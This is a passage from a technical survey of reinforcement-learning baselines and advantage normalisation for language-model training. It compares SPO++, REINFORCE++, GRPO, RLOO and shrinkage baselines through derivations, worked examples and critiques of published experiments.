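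SPO++ used a constant $\rho$ and a tighter cap on the loss from negative advantages, so the comparison mixes several changes. A shorter ablation on ALFWorld, with ten training steps and three seeds, isolated the token weighting, which improved a combined measure of learning speed and final reward by 10.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.0. The other changes together improved it by 2.3 points, with a standard deviation of 9.7, so they had no clear effect. The new tracker was only mildly tested, because the system never had two requests for the same prompt in progress at once.

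Ruan and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld gained more because response length is more closely related to success in long tasks. How often each task was revisited may also matter. ALFWorld had 128 tasks and 128 attempts per update, so each task came up about once per policy version. The mathematics set had 1,500 prompts, and about six policy versions passed between visits to the same prompt. By then an outcome's weight had fallen to $0.875^6\approx0.45$. After the first few visits, the latest outcome therefore made up about 55% of the baseline, and noise in the baseline added variance equal to roughly 38% of the reward's variance, compared with 7% on ALFWorld.

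The preliminary samples also add relatively more computation when training visits each prompt only a few times. Eight samples per prompt equaled 16% of the number of training responses on ALFWorld and 47% on mathematics.

SPO++ still needs tasks that repeat. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that also trains on one response per prompt but predicts rewards with a separate trained network, according to Ruan and colleagues. Its developers used it in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, and tested it in a simulation with a constantly changing environment. A stored average is little use there because it is based on rewards from before the environment changed.

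## Centring and scaling over the whole batch: REINFORCE++

Using the average reward over the current batch as the baseline doesn't require prompts to repeat, as a stored average does, or several responses to each prompt, as a group baseline does. The batch mean also always reflects the current policy. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and Shen, 2025) builds a training method on this baseline and adds batch normalisation of advantages. Like the single running average, the batch mean is the same for easy and hard prompts. A larger batch makes the mean more precise but no better suited to any particular prompt.

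### The algorithm for one response per prompt

REINFORCE++ keeps PPO's clipped objective and removes the critic. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The policy samples one response to each prompt in the batch, and the scorer gives each response a reward.
2. For every token, the method subtracts from the reward the KL penalties of that token and all later ones.
3. It subtracts the mean of these numbers over the batch.
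4. It divides by their standard deviation over the batch.
5. It updates the policy with the clipped objective, possibly several times on the same batch.

In symbols, with $T$ the last token of the response,

$$G_t=r(x,y)-\beta\sum_{u=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_u\mid s_u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_u\mid s_u)},\qquad \hat A_t=\frac{G_t-\operatorname{mean}(G)}{\operatorname{std}(G)}.$$

The sum is the full-step form of the KL penalty that ReMax can also use. REINFORCE++ subtracts a single number for the whole batch, whereas PPO with $\lambda=1$ subtracts the critic's prediction $V(s_t)$.

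GRPO puts its KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, and the two penalties differ when a token's probability has changed a lot. Let $x$ be the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The token's own penalty multiplies its score vector by $\beta\log x$ in REINFORCE++ and by $\beta(x-1)$ in GRPO. These multipliers are almost equal when $x$ is near 1. If the token is ten times more probable under the reference model than under the policy, they are $2.3\beta$ and $9\beta$. If it is ten times less probable, they are $-2.3\beta$ and $-0.9\beta$. GRPO's penalty is therefore weaker than that of REINFORCE++ on tokens that are more probable under the policy than under the reference model.

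### A small batch by hand

Suppose a batch contains one correct response of two tokens, with reward 1, and one wrong response of four tokens, with reward 0. Let $\beta=0.1$, and let the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model be 0.5 at every token, so that the penalty is 0.05 per token. The six values of $G_t$ have a mean of 0.225 and a standard deviation of 0.497.

| Response | Token | Reward minus remaining penalties | After subtracting the mean | After dividing by the standard deviation |
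|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.90 | 0.675 | 1.36 |
| Correct | 2 | 0.95 | 0.725 | 1.46 |
| Wrong | 1 | −0.20 | −0.425 | −0.85 |
| Wrong | 2 | −0.15 | −0.375 | −0.75 |
| Wrong | 3 | −0.10 | −0.325 | −0.65 |
| Wrong | 4 | −0.05 | −0.275 | −0.55 |

Earlier tokens get lower advantages because more penalties follow them. The wrong response counts twice as much as the correct one in the mean because it has twice as many tokens. Without the KL penalty, the mean would be 1/3, although half of the responses are correct. SPO++ uses the same token weighting in its centring step.

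Because the mean includes each response's own reward, the expected gradient is too small, by about half in this tiny batch and about 0.1% in a batch of 1,000. The standard deviation also depends on the sampled rewards, but it hardly varies between large batches, so it acts as a constant.

### The noise that a larger batch leaves in place

Let $\mu_x$ be the expected reward on prompt $x$, and $\bar\mu$ the average of $\mu_x$ over all prompts. In a large batch the baseline is practically equal to $\bar\mu$, if token weighting and the KL penalty are left aside. The mean squared advantage before scaling is then

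$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar\mu)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(r\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\big[(\mu_x-\bar\mu)^2\big].$$

The first term is the noise that remains even with a perfect baseline for each prompt. The second is the average squared gap between a prompt's mean and the batch mean, and it does not depend on the batch size. With success rates of 0.9 on prompt A and 0.2 on prompt B, the sum is 0.2475, the same as with the single running average.

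For rewards of 0 and 1, the sum always equals $\bar\mu(1-\bar\mu)$, so it depends only on overall accuracy. If a policy always solves half of the prompts and never solves the other half, there is nothing to learn from the batch, and a baseline for each prompt would make every advantage zero. With the batch mean of 0.5 as the baseline, every response instead gets an advantage of 1 or −1 after scaling. The contributions from these advantages cancel on average, but they only add noise in any one batch.

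Xu and Ding in effect tested this baseline when they removed SPO's per-prompt tracker, which made accuracy fall sharply.

### The variant that subtracts the group mean

Hu and colleagues also propose REINFORCE++-Baseline, often written "REINFORCE++ w/ Baseline". It samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward as a baseline, and then normalises over the batch. If the responses are equally long, the group-centred rewards already average to zero, so subtracting the batch mean has no effect and the normalisation only rescales them.

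The table gives the advantages on prompts A and B under the two methods and under GRPO, assuming large groups, a large batch and no KL penalty.

| Outcome | REINFORCE++ | REINFORCE++-Baseline | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on A | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Failure on A | −1.11 | −2.55 | −3.00 |
| Success on B | 0.90 | 2.26 | 2.00 |
| Failure on B | −1.11 | −0.57 | −0.50 |

If a success has advantage $a_1$ and a failure $a_0$, the expected update on a prompt with success rate $p$ is

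$$a_1\nabla_\theta p+a_0\nabla_\theta(1-p)=(a_1-a_0)\,\nabla_\theta p.$$

The two advantages differ by about 2.01 on both prompts for REINFORCE++ and 2.83 on both for the variant. The two methods' expected gradients therefore point in the same direction, but before scaling REINFORCE++ has about twice the mean squared advantage. For GRPO, the difference is a third larger on A than on B, which is the reweighting worked out earlier.

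The variant is much closer to GRPO than to REINFORCE++. When it beats GRPO, the result is evidence for scaling over the batch, but not for using the batch mean as a baseline, because the variant doesn't use it.

### The bias theorem

Hu and colleagues support scaling over the batch with a theorem about GRPO. They take $N$ responses to one prompt and assume rewards $r_i=\theta+\epsilon_i$, where $\theta$ is here the prompt's true mean and the $\epsilon_i$ are independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. GRPO's advantage is then

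$$A_i=\frac{\epsilon_i-\bar\epsilon}{D},$$

with $\bar\epsilon$ the average noise in the group and $D$ the group's standard deviation. They call the advantage unbiased if $\mathbb{E}[A_i\mid\epsilon_i]=\epsilon_i$, and prove that this fails for every finite $N\ge2$. The main reason is that an unusually good response also raises the standard deviation by which GRPO divides it.

The theorem is true, though one step of the proof is wrong. Hu and colleagues drop a term because the noise in the other rewards is symmetric about zero. But $D$ is not symmetric in that noise when $\epsilon_i$ is fixed at a nonzero value, so the term does not vanish. A shorter argument gives the same conclusion. No member of a group can lie more than $\sqrt{N-1}$ standard deviations from the group's mean, so $A_i$ is bounded, whereas $\epsilon_i$ is not. For example, with two responses the advantages are always 1 and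 −1, however large or small the difference in reward.

The criterion is too strict. It requires every advantage to have the right absolute size, so even halving all advantages counts as bias, although this only shortens the step. Batch normalisation doesn't meet the criterion either, because as $N$ grows, $A_i$ approaches $\epsilon_i/\sigma$, which equals $\epsilon_i$ only if $\sigma = 1$. Hu and colleagues present this limit as the reason for normalising over a large batch.

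A suitable criterion would be $\mathbb{E}[A_i\mid\epsilon_i]=c\,\epsilon_i$, with the same constant $c$ for all responses and prompts, because the expected update then keeps the direction of the true gradient. REINFORCE++-Baseline approaches this condition as its groups and batch grow. GRPO doesn't, because its constant differs between prompts even when the groups are very large. So the theorem reflects a real difference between the methods, although neither satisfies the criterion it uses.

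For the plain method there is a further difficulty. The model gives all $N$ rewards the same true mean, which is reasonable within a group and wrong across a batch of different prompts. With prompt means $\mu_x$, the normalised advantage approaches

$$\frac{\epsilon_i+(\mu_x-\bar\mu)}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{batch}}$ is the standard deviation of rewards over the whole batch. The extra term doesn't depend on which response the policy samples, so it causes no bias in the gradient. It is the gap that a larger batch leaves in place, and the theorem's assumption removes it from view.

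### Rewards of −1 and 1

Hu and colleagues recommend rewards of −1 and 1 for plain REINFORCE++ on tasks with automatic checks. They report that the variant works with either these or 0 and 1. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tricks or Traps?*, a comparison of training techniques first released in 2025, saw a similar pattern. In their runs on Qwen3 base models, normalising by the batch mean and standard deviation often led to collapse with rewards of 0 and 1. It worked well again with −1 and 1. (Jian Hu, the first author of *REINFORCE++*, is also an author of this paper, so the two reports are not fully independent.)

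Exact centring and scaling can't explain the difference. Changing from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 replaces $r$ by $2r-1$. The batch mean $m$ becomes $2m-1$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ becomes $2\sigma$, so

$$\frac{(2r-1)-(2m-1)}{2\sigma}=\frac{r-m}{\sigma}.$$

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant leaves every advantage unchanged. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reward scale acts through the standard deviation, but the numerator changes by the same factor.

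The intuition behind symmetric rewards applies to methods that don't centre rewards. Using rewards of −1 and 1 is equivalent to subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the usual rewards of 0 and 1, then doubling the result. That baseline is good when the policy solves about half of its prompts, but the benefit disappears once the code subtracts the actual mean.

The difference must therefore come from outside the formula. In REINFORCE++, one candidate is the KL penalty inside the reward, because doubling the spread of the rewards without changing $\beta$ halves the penalty's relative weight. In the small batch above, the advantages of the wrong response range from −0.85 to −0.55 with rewards of 0 and 1, and from −0.78 to −0.63 with rewards of −1 and 1, which is about half as wide.

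Reward clipping is another possible explanation. Hu and colleagues mention limiting rewards to preset bounds, which could affect the two schemes differently. A default reward of 0 for responses that the checker can't read could also do so, since 0 means failure in one scheme and a middling result in the other. Chance differences between runs may also contribute. No published experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

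### Tests by the developers of REINFORCE++

Hu and colleagues argue that computing a separate baseline for each prompt makes the policy overfit simple prompts and exploit flaws in the reward model. A valid baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so it can't cause these problems that way, but it could speed up overfitting by reducing noise. GRPO's scaling could also contribute, as could training on several responses to the same prompt, which reduces the variety of prompts in a batch.

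One experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only the 30 questions of AIME-24 and tested it on AIME-25. GRPO scored 95.0% on the training questions and 0.0% on the test, while REINFORCE++ scored 71.0% and 2.5%. The GRPO model's responses had shrunk to an average of 30 tokens, compared with 425 for REINFORCE++, so it had evidently memorised answers.

GRPO's scaling probably explains much of this. In a group of eight with one success, GRPO gives that success an advantage of 2.65. In a batch with 71% accuracy, REINFORCE++ gives every success an advantage of 0.64, however rare success is on that question. A model trained with GRPO therefore learns a lucky answer to a hard question about four times as fast. This is useful on a large training set but harmful on a set of 30 questions repeated many times.

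A test score of 2.5% is weak evidence of better generalisation. Hu and colleagues also report 40.0% for REINFORCE++ when the model has 16 attempts per question, but a 2.5% chance of success per attempt on every question would already give about 33%. GRPO's corresponding score is 0.4%, which cannot be a share of 30 questions, since solving one would give 3.3%. The comparison also omits the model's score before training, so the 2.5% could be a decline.

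A second experiment used Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M and varied only how they computed advantages. REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 across puzzles with different numbers of characters, and GRPO averaged 55.7. GRPO was slightly ahead with two or three characters, but with eight, a size absent from training, REINFORCE++ scored 36 and GRPO scored 20.

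This is the best result for the plain method, but overfitting does not explain it well. If GRPO had overfitted, it should have had the higher training reward, but REINFORCE++ ended higher in training too. GRPO's reward rose quickly and then levelled off, with responses of about 600 tokens against 1,000 for REINFORCE++. Its run may have settled early on reasoning too short for the larger puzzles. Hu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

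A third experiment trained the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model on about 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset. Each step used 32 questions with eight answers each, so the experiment compared the batch mean with group baselines on the same kind of batch.

| Test | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| AIME-24 | 18.96 | 21.04 |
| AMC-23 | 59.22 | 60.47 |
| MATH-500 | 73.00 | 72.00 |

Hu and colleagues label the first two rows as results for eight attempts, but the numbers instead fit averages over 16 attempts. On that reading, GRPO got 91 of 480 answers right on AIME-24 and REINFORCE++ got 101. REINFORCE++ also got eight more right out of 640 on AMC-23, but five fewer out of 500 on MATH-500. Differences this small could be due to chance. Using the batch mean worked about as well as GRPO, which suggests that its extra noise did little harm in this setting.

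Training with a reward model gave similar results. The two methods scored almost the same on a chat benchmark. Hu and colleagues then tested the trained models on mathematics and programming, where REINFORCE++ averaged 85.45, GRPO 83.46 and REINFORCE++-Baseline 83.12. More than two thirds of the lead over GRPO comes from HumanEval, a programming test on which REINFORCE++ solved 141 of 164 problems and GRPO 132. During training, GRPO reached a higher reward and moved further from the reference model, which Hu and colleagues interpret as exploiting the reward model. A comparison at equal KL divergence would test this interpretation better, because a method that learns faster also moves further in the same number of steps.

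In the last experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained to solve competition problems using Python. It generated 16 responses per question, and each response received a reward of 0 or 1. The scores are accuracies averaged over 32 attempts.

| Test | REINFORCE++-Baseline | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.83 | 31.66 | 30.20 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.18 | 21.87 | 21.66 |
| HMMT 2025 | 17.91 | 16.97 | 15.00 |
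| HMMT 2024 | 18.95 | 17.70 | 18.43 |
| CMIMC | 25.62 | 24.68 | 23.95 |
| Mean | 24.10 | 22.58 | 21.85 |

Hu and colleagues write that the variant won on every test, but GRPO scored higher on AIME 2024. About 70% of the variant's average lead over GRPO comes from AIME 2025. They left the plain method out of this experiment because they found that subtracting the group mean was crucial for stable training on such hard problems. That choice is evidence against the batch mean. When most attempts fail, subtracting the group mean gives zero advantage to every response on a question the policy never solves, while subtracting the batch mean gives those responses a negative advantage.

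### How far GRPO's scaling shifts the gradient

If GRPO used exact standard deviations, the extra influence it gives to very easy and very hard prompts would have no upper limit, because $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ goes to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. With small groups, this extra influence stays within narrow bounds.

For 0-or-1 rewards the effect can be worked out exactly. Let $\hat\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the rewards in a sampled group. The formula $(a_1-a_0)\nabla_\theta p$ still holds if $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the average advantages of a success and a failure. Since the advantages in a group sum to zero, and their products with the rewards average to $\hat\sigma$, the expected gradient for GRPO is

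$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma]}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla_\theta p.$$

On a single prompt, GRPO's expected gradient therefore has the right direction for any group size. Bias enters only when prompts with different factors share a batch. With the theorem's normal rewards, the direction may be wrong even on a single prompt.

With eight responses per prompt, the factor is 2.33 for prompt A and 2.11 for prompt B, so A gains about 10% in influence relative to B. Exact standard deviations would give it 33%. The factor is lowest, at 1.86, when the success rate is one half, and it approaches $\sqrt7\approx2.65$ as the success rate nears zero or one. No prompt can therefore gain more than about 43% relative to another. With 16 responses, the largest possible ratio between two prompts' factors is about 2.

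Small groups have this effect because many of them contain no variation in reward. On prompt A, 43% of groups of eight are all correct and contribute nothing to the gradient, which offsets much of the extra weight that GRPO gives to the remaining groups.

### Outside comparisons of the two scales

Larger studies have mostly found little difference between scaling by prompt and by batch. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study which training choices matter as compute grows. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with 48 prompts per step and 16 responses to each. All three options they compared subtracted the prompt's mean reward, then either divided by the prompt's standard deviation, divided by the batch's, or left the result unscaled.

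The three choices of scale performed similarly. Khatri and colleagues chose the batch's standard deviation because it did slightly better and they considered it theoretically sound. They kept it in their final recipe after runs of 16,000 GPU-hours in which they reversed one choice at a time. Three repeated runs of the recipe gave an error margin of 0.02 in the final pass rate, so the study could have missed a smaller effect. The recipe also drops prompts whose responses all earn the same reward and stops using those with a pass rate of 0.9 or more. The remaining prompts are more similar in difficulty, so the choice of scale matters less.

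*Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on its reasoning model, describes a similar comparison within GRPO. Scaling over a minibatch, over each group or not at all made no significant difference to test performance or to the growth in response length. Mistral scaled over the minibatch to avoid giving extra weight to easy and hard questions.

Liu and colleagues did find differences when they trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 problems. Each training step used 128 prompts with eight responses per prompt. Theirs is the only one of these outside studies that tested the batch mean as a baseline. With rewards of 0 and 1, normalising by the group's mean and standard deviation gave more stable training and better final performance than normalising by the batch's, on both model sizes.

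They traced part of the instability to dividing by the standard deviation. On easy problems the policy soon answers nearly everything correctly, so the batch standard deviation becomes very small. At 98% accuracy it is 0.14, and dividing by it gives each failure an advantage of −7 and each success 0.14. Removing the division stabilised training on the easy set and made little difference on the hard one, where rewards stayed more varied.

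In a further test, they kept the group mean and found that dividing by the batch's standard deviation gave better results than dividing by the group's. They recommend using the same advantages as REINFORCE++-Baseline, with a loss averaged over tokens.

### The curvature argument for prompt-level scaling

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends GRPO's scaling as a way of choosing a suitable step size for each prompt. An optimiser can safely take longer steps where the gradient changes slowly. For a simplified policy with fixed features, the paper proves that the curvature of a prompt's expected reward is at most a constant times the reward variance, $p(1-p)$. The gradient therefore changes more slowly on prompts with low reward variance, and dividing by the standard deviation lengthens the steps on those prompts.

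Their first convergence result gives GRPO a better guarantee than REINFORCE when the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. For prompts A and B it is 0.35. GRPO has a larger effective step size than REINFORCE in the proof when a prompt's standard deviation is below 0.4, so at least part of the improvement comes from longer steps.

The result also assumes that the gradients of different prompts are orthogonal, so that progress on one prompt never harms another and changing the prompts' weights has no downside. Critics of GRPO's scaling worry about the case where prompts compete and the weights determine which ones the policy favours. Ge and colleagues measured the gradients during training and found them nearly orthogonal at first but increasingly coupled later.

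Like Khatri and colleagues, they subtract the prompt's mean in every run and vary only the scale. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

| Model and test | Prompt's standard deviation | Batch's standard deviation | No scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, easy GSM8K problems | 97.2 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| 1.5B, hard GSM8K problems | 87.1 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 58.3 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
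| 7B, MATH training prompts | 85.9 | 85.4 | 86.1 |

On the smaller model, prompt-level scaling scored 1.1 to 2.6 points higher than batch-level scaling, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 1.3 points between seeds. The advantage appeared only after about 100 steps, when success rates on different prompts had begun to spread out. On the larger model, the three options were indistinguishable. That model already solved 68% of its training prompts at the start, so few prompts produced a gradient, and those had similar success rates. In a single 7B run on harder problems, prompt-level scaling scored about 2 points higher than batch-level scaling on a test of AMC problems.

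An earlier abstract of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* reported that scaling consistently improved stability, but the 7B results limit that claim. Ge and colleagues also propose IS-GRPO, which samples prompts in proportion to their estimated standard deviation and then divides by it. In the exact version, the two operations cancel on average, so the expected update again follows the gradient of the average reward. IS-GRPO reached 87.1% on the 7B training prompts, one percentage point above the run without scaling, probably because it stopped generating responses to prompts the model had already solved.

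## How much variance each baseline removes, as measured

Most of the experiments so far compared baselines by the trained model's accuracy, which also depends on how advantages are scaled, the number of prompts in a batch and chance. A few studies have measured variance directly, and their results suggest that a better baseline helps most when a method samples only one or two responses per prompt, and helps little when it samples eight.

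### Four things to measure

The measure that takes the least extra compute is the spread of the advantages, which the training code computes anyway. Xu and Ding's figure of nearly 50% for SPO uses this measure. It leaves out the score vectors, so it can rank baselines wrongly, as it did in the two-token example.

A related measure is the baseline error, the mean squared difference between the baseline and the prompt's true expected reward. To estimate the true expected reward, researchers freeze the policy, sample a hundred or more responses to each prompt and average their rewards. If the baseline is independent of the response, the mean squared advantage equals the reward's variance plus the baseline error, so a better baseline can reduce only the baseline error.

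This sum fails when a response's own reward enters its baseline. With eight responses per prompt, subtracting the plain group mean in the A/B example gives a mean squared advantage of 0.109, compared with 0.125 for the true expected rewards. But the group mean also shortens the expected gradient by an eighth, so the lower figure doesn't mean it removed more noise. Correcting for the shorter gradient gives 0.143, the same as leave-one-out.

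Most training software also logs the gradient norm. For an unbiased estimate $\hat g$,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2=\|\nabla_\theta J\|^2+\mathcal V,$$

so the norm mixes the true gradient with the gradient variance $\mathcal V$. It is more useful as an alarm. In their experiments on the optimal token baseline, Li and colleagues saw the norm surge at the point where the competing methods collapsed.

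Gradient variance itself can be estimated from micro-batches, the smaller pieces into which training software splits a batch to fit it in memory. Let $g_1,\dots,g_M$ be the average gradients of $M$ equally large micro-batches and $\bar g$ their mean. Then

$$\widehat{\mathcal V}=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i=1}^M\|g_i-\bar g\|^2=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\Big(\sum_i\|g_i\|^2-\frac1M\Big\|\sum_i g_i\Big\|^2\Big).$$

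Dividing the sum of squared deviations by $M-1$ estimates the variance of one micro-batch's gradient, and dividing again by $M$ estimates the variance of the average over all $M$ micro-batches. For a model with a single weight and two micro-batches with gradients 3 and 5, the estimate is $2/(2\cdot1)=1$. The right-hand form needs only running totals, so the code doesn't have to keep every gradient. The micro-batches should be independent, so all responses to one prompt belong in the same micro-batch.

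This estimate also has limitations. It measures distance from the method's own average update, so it cannot detect bias, and it changes with the scale of the advantages.

### Why final accuracy is an indirect test

Changing the baseline can alter gradient noise a lot without changing accuracy much. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced GRPO's group mean with a constant. A constant of 0 gives only correct responses a nonzero advantage, while a constant of 1 does this only for wrong ones. Both versions reached about the same single-attempt accuracy as standard GRPO, although on a prompt with a success rate of 0.9, the mean squared advantage is 0.9 with the constant 0 and 0.1 with the constant 1. A large enough batch can apparently average out this ninefold difference.

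Accuracy also depends on scaling and clipping, so a difference in accuracy is weak evidence about variance unless the compared runs are otherwise identical.

### Shrinkage: mixing the prompt mean with the batch mean

Zeng and colleagues treat the baseline error as a sum of variance and squared bias. Suppose each of many prompts gets $K$ responses. The mean reward for one prompt is correct on average, but it is noisy, with an error of

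$$v=\frac1K\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(r\mid x)\big].$$

The mean over a large batch has the same error as in REINFORCE++, the variance of the prompts' expected rewards, $s=\operatorname{Var}_x(\mu_x)$. (Here $s$ is a number, unrelated to the score vector.)

Their shrinkage baseline gives weight $1-\lambda$ to the prompt mean and $\lambda$ to the batch mean. In a large batch its error is $(1-\lambda)^2v+\lambda^2s$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

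$$\lambda^*=\frac{v}{s+v},\qquad \text{error}=\frac{vs}{s+v}.$$

This error is lower than both $v$ and $s$, so the best mixture beats either mean alone, unless one of them already has zero error. The idea comes from the statisticians Charles Stein and Willard James, who showed that pulling several sample means towards a common value can reduce their total error. Their theorem assumes normally distributed data. Rewards of 0 and 1 aren't normally distributed, so Zeng and colleagues derive the weight without that assumption.

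The simple mixture includes each response's own reward. To keep the gradient unbiased, the method averages the other $K-1$ responses to the prompt, and averages the batch over the other prompts. With $n$ prompts in the batch, the best weight becomes

$$\lambda^*=\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{v'}{s+v'},\qquad v'=\frac{1}{K-1}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(r\mid x)\big].$$

The code estimates $\lambda$ from the other prompts' rewards, so the weight is independent of the response as well.

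In the A/B example, the average reward variance is 0.125 and the variance of the two success rates is 0.1225. With four responses per prompt, $v'=0.125/3\approx0.042$, and in a large batch

$$\lambda^*=\frac{0.042}{0.1225+0.042}\approx0.25.$$

If one of the other three responses to a prompt B succeeds, their mean is 0.33. With a batch mean of 0.55, the mixed baseline is $0.75\times0.33+0.25\times0.55\approx0.39$, which is further from the true mean of 0.2 than 0.33 is. The mixture still lowers the mean squared advantage from 0.167 to 0.156, because it moves the baseline closer to the true mean for more samples than it moves it away.

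The published code shrinks the prompt means toward the batch mean less than it should in theory. It estimates $s$ from the spread of the prompts' sample means, but noise in those means raises their spread to about $s+v$. The computed weight on the batch mean is therefore about $v/(s+2v)$, which cannot exceed one half. Zeng and colleagues write that the baseline becomes the batch mean when prompt means are very noisy, but in the code it moves only halfway from the prompt mean to the batch mean.

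This seems to do little harm in practice. In the A/B example with four responses, the weight is 0.17 instead of 0.25, but the mean squared advantage rises only from 0.156 to 0.157. Zeng and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using logic puzzles, an arithmetic game and a mixture of the two. In all three cases, the gradient variance was lowest near $\lambda = 0.4$, close to the code's estimates.

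### From baseline error to gradient variance

A large reduction in baseline error brings a much smaller reduction in gradient variance, because most of the variance comes from the response's own reward. Under the approximation used earlier for leave-one-out with $K$ responses per prompt, replacing that baseline with the prompt's exact expected reward would remove only a fraction $1/K$ of the variance.

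Zeng and colleagues tested both steps on Qwen3-4B-Base. They measured baseline error by comparing each baseline with the average of many sampled rewards. For the gradient, they computed a nearly exact value from 256 responses to each of 128 questions, then measured how much gradients from batches of 64 questions differed from it. The table shows the improvement of shrinkage over leave-one-out, which also appears to be the reference point for the gradient figures.

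| Responses per prompt | Reduction in baseline error | Reduction in squared distance from the true gradient | Limit for a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.4% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 25.1% | 8.6% | 25% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 5.7% | 12.5% |

The A/B example predicts the errors surprisingly well. With the weights the code would compute, the baseline error falls by 38%, 23% and 12%. The test also included ReMax and REINFORCE++. Shrinkage had the lowest baseline error of the four methods at every number of responses.

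The reductions during training were larger. In four pairs of runs, on models including Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the micro-batch estimate of gradient variance was 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1% lower with shrinkage than with leave-one-out.

The baseline alone probably doesn't explain the two largest figures. The main runs sampled between four and eight responses per prompt, so even a perfect forecast should remove no more than 25% of the noise. After the first steps, the two runs in each pair also had different policies. If shrinkage helped one policy learn faster, that policy would settle more prompts, and settled prompts produce less noise. Measurements at a fixed policy are a better guide to the baseline's effect in a single step.

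On Knights and Knaves puzzles with four characters, shrinkage reached 75.9% accuracy and leave-one-out 58.4%. With eight characters and a harder training set, they reached 25.4% and 16.8%. At a fixed policy, shrinkage with four responses reduced gradient variance by 14.7% on these puzzles. The accuracy gaps may be this large because faster early learning compounds over a run, but chance could also account for part of them.

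In a smaller test that supports the reasoning behind the weight $\lambda$, Zeng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mixtures of easy and hard puzzles. The computed $\lambda$ fell as the difficulty became more varied, as the formula requires. The shrinkage baseline beat the leave-one-out baseline by 5.4 points on the most uniform mixture, 6.2 on the middle one and 3.1 on the most varied.

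### Six baselines on GSM8K

The most complete comparison of accuracy used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which solved 40.0% of GSM8K's test problems before training. Zeng and colleagues trained it for 500 steps with 64 questions per step and five random seeds per setting. The table shows average final accuracy in per cent. "Batch leave-one-out" subtracts the average reward over the other prompts in the batch.

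| Baseline | 2 responses | 4 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.68 | 56.24 | 58.28 |
| RLOO | 54.49 | 56.34 | 58.31 |
| ReMax | 54.70 | 56.47 | 57.76 |
| REINFORCE++ | 54.82 | 55.27 | 57.30 |
| Batch leave-one-out | 54.19 | 56.06 | 57.22 |
| Shrinkage | 55.22 | 57.33 | 58.93 |

Most gaps in the table are less than two standard errors, small enough to be noise. Across the 18 settings, the standard deviation between seeds is typically about 0.75 points, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of nearly half a point. Individual seeds of REINFORCE++ with four responses ranged from 53.7% to 56.8%, a wider range than the gap between the best and worst methods in any column.

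Shrinkage is the only method that stands out, leading RLOO by 0.7, 1.0 and 0.6 points. None of these leads would be convincing alone, but their average of 0.8 points is about three times its standard error.

There is also weaker evidence that the batch mean falls behind the prompt mean as the number of responses per prompt grows. REINFORCE++ and batch leave-one-out match RLOO with two responses but trail it by about a point with eight. The theory predicts this, since only the prompt mean improves with added responses. In the A/B example, the two means are almost equally accurate with two responses.

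GRPO and RLOO are nearly indistinguishable with four or eight responses. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, similarly tells readers to expect RLOO to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind". ReMax does about as well as RLOO overall, although its baseline can only be 0 or 1 on these problems. The sampling temperature of 0.7 may help ReMax by keeping samples close to the greedy response.

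Several low-compute baselines can train a half-billion-parameter model about equally well on grade-school arithmetic. This is weak evidence for how they compare on tasks with much longer responses or a wider range of difficulty.

### Noise relative to the size of the gradient

In *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025) divide the estimated variance per response by the squared length of the average gradient, so that methods that scale their advantages differently can be compared. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with 32 prompts per batch and eight responses per prompt. Their own baseline weights the other responses' rewards by squared score length, following the formula for $b^*$, and requires an extra backward pass for each response.

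| Method | Noise-to-signal ratio | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17,400 | 81.05 | 69.40 | 24.11 |
| RLOO | 16,700 | 83.93 | 70.60 | 23.81 |
| ReMax | 16,300 | 82.41 | 70.80 | 24.55 |
| GRPO | 14,300 | 85.60 | 70.20 | 23.07 |
| Score-weighted baseline | 13,400 | 85.90 | 71.80 | 25.74 |

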